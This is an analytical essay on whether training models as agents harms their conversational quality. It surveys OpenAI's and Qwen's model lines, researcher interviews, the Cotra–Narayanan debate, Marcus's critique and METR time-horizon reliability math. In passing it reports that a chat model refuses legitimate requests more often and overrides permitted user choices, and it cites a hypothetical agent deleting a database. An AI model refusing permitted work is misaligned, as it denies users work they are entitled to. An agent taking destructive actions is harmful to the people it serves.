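Comparing newer models directly with GPT-4.5 has become harder. OpenAI removed both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, so ordinary users can no longer give the same request to GPT-4.5, the old favourite, and its successors. The best test would be for people with their own writing projects to rate stories by GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI has acknowledged a problem with writing twice in one year, but without such a test it is unclear whether the later problem was smaller than the earlier one.

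### Qwen went the other way

Alibaba's Qwen team released its hybrid Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a direct mode, in April 2025. In July it dropped this design and began training separate Instruct and Thinking models to get better quality from each.

Qwen's change is the clearest example of a developer trying one model for two purposes and deciding against it. It is consistent with the leakage between modes that Wang and colleagues found. One model that does both is easier for customers to run than two, so Qwen probably saw a real difference in quality when it decided to split the model.

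Qwen, however, separated fast answers from slow ones, not chatbots from agents, and both chatbots and agents can use either kind of answer. A refund agent might need a quick decision on a routine case and long reasoning on a disputed one, while a writer might want instant suggestions for a character's name and slower work on a plot. Qwen's split therefore supports the general idea that two behaviours can interfere with each other in one model, but it is much weaker evidence on whether handling refunds dependably interferes with writing varied stories.

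When OpenAI merged coding into GPT-5.4, it kept separate models for quick replies (Instant) and long reasoning (Thinking), much as Qwen had done eight months before. By October, GPT-6 Sol covered both. The two companies' choices are therefore less opposed than they look, since both separated the modes for a time. OpenAI doesn't say on its product pages whether it recombined them because larger models separate the modes more cleanly or because it cared more about a simple menu.

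### What OpenAI sells in late 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI sold no model only for coding, but it did not offer the same models everywhere. The Spanish news agency Europa Press reports in *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) that the ChatGPT app has a Chat tab for conversation, quick questions and real-time revision, and a Work tab with an agent mode for delegating complex tasks with several steps. The table shows where OpenAI's help page places its recent models.

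| Model | Chat | Work and Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Yes, in a version for conversation | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Only at the highest level, called Pro | Yes |

Three of these five models are available only in agentic products, but OpenAI doesn't present them as unfit for conversation, so their separation doesn't vindicate the argument. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Terra out of Chat even though Leviim describes it as a model for visual reasoning, computer use and writing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* distinguishes those two models by task difficulty and price, presenting Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work.

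Price explains much of the rest. Leviim lists a million input tokens at $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $2 for GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI uses for free chats. The eighty-fold difference between Astra and Luna is reason enough not to use Astra for simple requests such as recipes. The pattern can also run in the opposite direction. In July, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), free users could use the new GPT-5.6 Terra only in Work and Codex, while their ordinary chats stayed on an older model.

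The products also differ in their settings. In Chat, users choose how long the model should reason, and answers can include charts and interactive elements. The amount of text that a model can take into account at once ranges from 27,000 tokens for instant replies on the free plan to a default of 500,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex. The free plan's smaller limit alone could make the model seem forgetful in a long conversation about a novel, and a user might easily blame the model's training instead.

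On 23 November, six days after the launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for the Chat tab, "optimized for everyday conversation". This is the best recent evidence that OpenAI sees a need for some separation. It also reverses the Codex arrangement of 2025, when OpenAI tuned a version of a general model for agents. Now OpenAI releases the model for work first and then adapts a version for chat. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the chat version had extra training or only different instructions and settings. If the instructions account for most of the difference, that supports the reply that one model can behave differently in each job.

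Most of the improvements that OpenAI advertised for conversation would be just as welcome in an agent. Europa Press lists better handling of detailed instructions and web searches, more accurate reading of small print in photographs, and product comparisons that focus on what matters to the user, such as price or location. The model is also supposed to judge better when to suggest a next step, such as an alert when a price drops. The list doesn't mention varied stories or a livelier style, the kinds of improvement the argument would lead one to expect.

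The chat version may even have become less responsive in one respect. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own safety report on the model. According to the summary, the model follows instructions more reliably, but it refuses legitimate requests slightly more often and holds more firmly to OpenAI's default behaviour when users are entitled to depart from it. A writer who asks for a bleaker ending than the model would normally give might not get one. The article is short and AI-assisted, so some details may be wrong. If the summary is accurate, this version became somewhat harder for users to adjust even though OpenAI tuned it for conversation, so tuning it for agents can't have been the cause.

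Not all other developers have followed OpenAI. DeepSeek and Zhipu also train general-purpose models, and people use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both to chat and to run agents. But KAT-Coder-V2, an agentic coding model, came out in the same year that OpenAI gave up its coding line. A smaller developer may do better to build one excellent coding model than to compete with ChatGPT at everything, and that would be sensible even if chat and agentic work didn't conflict.

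## What forecasters and researchers expected of agents

Many forecasters have predicted how soon agents will do useful work unattended, but few have asked whether training a model as an agent makes it a worse chatbot. Some of the predictions about timing depend on reliability or creativity, and enough has happened by late 2026 to score several of them provisionally.

### Two sets of interviews with AI researchers

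In 2024, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for the research group Epoch AI, and they disagreed about how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. Two expected little help with research itself. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. All eight thought AI would help mainly with coding and debugging, and much less with choosing hypotheses or interpreting results.

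Two of the four who had named reliability as an obstacle expected it to improve substantially within the five years, while neither of the two who had named novelty expected much improvement. Novelty looked like the harder problem, though the numbers are tiny.

One interviewee explained how an unreliable agent can spoil research. If the agent tests a method from a published paper and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake in the code, and may discard a good idea.

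The five years run until 2029, but so far the optimists' forecasts of the pace of progress look more accurate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

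One of Owen's pessimists called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. In a pilot trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. This doesn't refute the pessimist's estimate, which was for a whole job, because the trial covered only one task with an easily measured goal.

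Later results support the interviewees' distinction between implementing ideas and having them. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

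Field, Douglas and Krueger found much the same distinction in a larger set of interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They spoke to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Some said AI lacked "creativity" or "research taste". Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. That fits the behavior of the research agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, which started with reasonable ideas but dropped them on weak evidence.

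One PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is most common in their data. Of the findings in both studies, this comment comes closest to the argument's second step, that training for dependability reduces creativity. But the student was describing how models learn in general and didn't attribute this tendency to agentic training.

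Current models are excellent at some things, such as mathematics, and much weaker at others, such as creative writing. A startup founder thought that a model with more even abilities would be more likely to speed up its own development, because it wouldn't get stuck on tasks it was bad at. If so, a company that wants to automate research has a reason to keep its agents creative and to prefer general-purpose models to dedicated agentic ones.

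Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher guessed that agents were about five doublings away from tasks that take a person 40 hours, which would take until spring 2027 at the assumed four months per doubling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents could do such tasks by November 2026. The company researchers have therefore been more accurate about task length, but METR's results on judgement give some support to the academics who saw major obstacles.

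Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep these models for internal use, mostly to protect a competitive advantage or save scarce computing power. Separate lines of models could therefore appear even if agentic work and conversation didn't conflict.

### Whether unreliability will keep the effects gradual

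Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and now at METR, debated what to expect of agents with Arvind Narayanan in Asterisk in April 2025. Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 appeared, everyone expected working agents within a week. Builders then ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text an agent reads. Narayanan thought that agents would have to learn to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks in real organisations. Because that takes time, he expected the effects on the wider world to spread over decades.

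Cotra doubted that reliability was a separate problem. She thought models might lack just one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that reliability could follow quickly once these reached human level. This view has some mathematical support, because repairing errors in long tasks can help as much as avoiding them. Narayanan accepted that the reliability gap could close quickly, but thought it probably wouldn't.

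They also differed on how specialised agents would be. Cotra expected companies to aim for one very general system, training it on code, games and simulated tasks in the hope that the skills would transfer. Narayanan's account implies many narrower products, each improved through its own use. A refund agent and a shopping agent might then differ from each other as much as either differs from a chatbot, so it would be a mistake to treat agentic models as a single category.

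When Cotra asked, Narayanan agreed that certain developments would change his mind. One was a general assistant that, by 2026, could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. Another was an agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had a high first-attempt success rate on property websites, which is a step toward such agents, but the most consistent agents in Princeton's tests still gave different results when they repeated the same task.

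Narayanan also agreed that seeing AI companies hand broad authority to their own systems would be very strong evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest available evidence, though its main finding is about the speed of progress rather than how much authority the models have. Cotra's worry that the largest effects would appear first inside AI companies now looks fairly prescient, but Narayanan can fairly reply that he was predicting gradual effects on everyone else.

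### What the Princeton group and Gary Marcus inferred

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that slow gains in reliability may partly explain why agents had not rapidly changed the labour market. They expect reliability to hold agents back unless developers work on it directly. They also list three ways they could be wrong.

The researchers used some judgement in choosing their measures, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Accuracy might become so high that the remaining errors stop mattering. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think this would take a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. A shop that processes 1,000 refunds a night would on average make one mistake a night at 99.9% and one every hundred nights at 99.999%.

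The last possibility is that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy but still quickly. A straight line through the researchers' early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. It also predates their correction of the consistency formula, so the three-year figure deserves little weight.

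Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods will improve every aspect of an agent or whether each aspect will need its own painstaking work. They also suggest that an agent could explore different strategies during development and then follow one fixed plan in use. For example, the same model might try varied approaches while developers look for a good refund procedure, then follow that procedure consistently afterwards.

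The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the problem lies deeper than training. On 1 January 2025 he predicted that companies would hype agents all year but that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". That summer, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, he judged the prediction right so far, citing a test in which agents failed up to 70% of the time on some tasks. By then his prediction had held up better than that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected AI to match a PhD student that year.

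Marcus argues that language models mimic the words people use when completing a task without understanding what they are doing. An agent may delete a database because it doesn't understand what deletion means, and a task with many steps gives it many chances to make mistakes. Marcus therefore doubts that language models will ever be a sound basis for agents, and instead proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, along with detailed models of how the world works.

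If Marcus is right, the argument's fifth step fails, because more agentic training would not give a language model the understanding it lacks. But language models have since improved much more than his account would suggest. When Marcus wrote, METR estimated that the longest task a leading model could complete half the time was about two hours long, and a working week is now within reach. His complaint that agents are unreliable has held up better than his explanation of why. Agents that run code and check it with ordinary software also combine neural networks with explicit rules to some extent, so it is hard to say what would cleanly test his claim.

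### How the required success rate changes a forecast

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR runs the model on many tasks, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

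METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. An operator who knew which tasks the agent always completed could use it for those without supervision.

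To estimate success at other lengths, forecasters need a formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares this to radioactive decay, and gives one reason to expect it: a task consists of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

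Ord changed his mind after a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026). In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the risk of failure per minute falls during a task. The exponent t/h becomes (t/h)^k, where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and k = 1 would mean a constant risk. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, so the falling risk doesn't prove that agents become more careful as they go.

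The table applies both formulas to GPT-5's 50% horizon.

| Success rate required | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes | not given |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | not given |

The falling-risk formula comes closer at 80%, but neither figure for 99% is trustworthy. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's own curve implies, and that the data don't show which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

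Faisal, citing The Information, reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that holds at every success rate, models will complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about nine months after they first complete them half the time. Reaching 99% would take nearly two years if the risk of failure is constant and about three if it falls. Forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore differ by years on when an agent can run overnight unsupervised.

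The same formula shows why general progress may also make models somewhat more dependable. With k at 0.6, GPT-5 should complete a one-hour task about 66% of the time, and a model with a 40-hour horizon about 93% of the time. Hamilton found that k hardly changed as models improved. METR reports very similar trends at success rates of 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher rates.

If agentic training adds dependability beyond what general progress brings, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons should be smaller for a dedicated agentic model than for a general one. METR has measured GPT-5.3-Codex and the general models released before and after it, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so anyone could test this with its published data.

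The time horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) expanded its test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that tasks from 2 to 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

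Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is even for insiders to predict agents' capabilities. In January 2026, Cotra's central guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra then raised the guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Faisal reports roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, well above Cotra's first guess and well below the second.

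Agents look much less capable in real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizon in real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

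Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from other test scores; METR did not measure it. Critics have also objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra raised the related point that as AI takes over one kind of problem, people are left with the kinds it can't solve. Even so, it is hard to attribute all of a hundredfold gap to these problems. Epoch AI also cautions that the recent acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

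### What each view predicts

These forecasters disagree about why agents fall short, and each explanation implies something different about separate models.

| Explanation | Models companies will sell | Dependable agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic work and conversation conflict | Lasting separate lines, each better at its own job | Arrive sooner once developers specialise |
| Reliability needs its own slow work (Narayanan, Rabanser and colleagues) | Products specialised by task | Lag well behind average success |
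| Language models are the wrong foundation (Marcus) | Separate lines don't help | Need a different design |
| Reliability follows from a few general abilities (Cotra) | One general model that improves at both | Could arrive suddenly |

The view in the first row has held up worst so far. OpenAI merged its coding models into its general ones with little apparent loss, although its chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol leaves some room for that view to recover. Cotra's view fits the merger and the steady growth of time horizons. The Princeton group's explanation best fits the poor results on real work. The views in the second and last rows are compatible for now, since general models could keep improving at both jobs and still take years to become dependable enough to work unsupervised.

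Only a few people have made predictions directly about dedicated versus general-purpose models. Shapiro called for models built as agents from the start, while Altman expected good general-purpose models to dominate. Ng's account of how narrow abilities move into general models is consistent with Altman's view. The other forecasts in this section are only indirectly relevant, because neither group of interviewers asked about a conflict between agents and chatbots, and METR doesn't test conversation. An incorrect forecast about agents is therefore little evidence about whether a combined model has to be worse at conversation.

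Expert opinion is limited evidence here. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through recommendations and professional contacts. The researchers' views also varied by employer, which could mean that those inside the companies had better information or a stronger incentive to believe in their products. In a larger survey that Owen cites, researchers' predictions of when AI research would be automated ranged from years to centuries away and changed with the wording of the question.

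Both groups of interviewees thought their research required new ideas as well as dependable execution. Researchers are more reliable judges of what their own work requires than of whether one kind of training damages another ability, because experience of using models doesn't reveal such damage. The people best placed to test for it work at AI companies and are rarely free to publish what they find.
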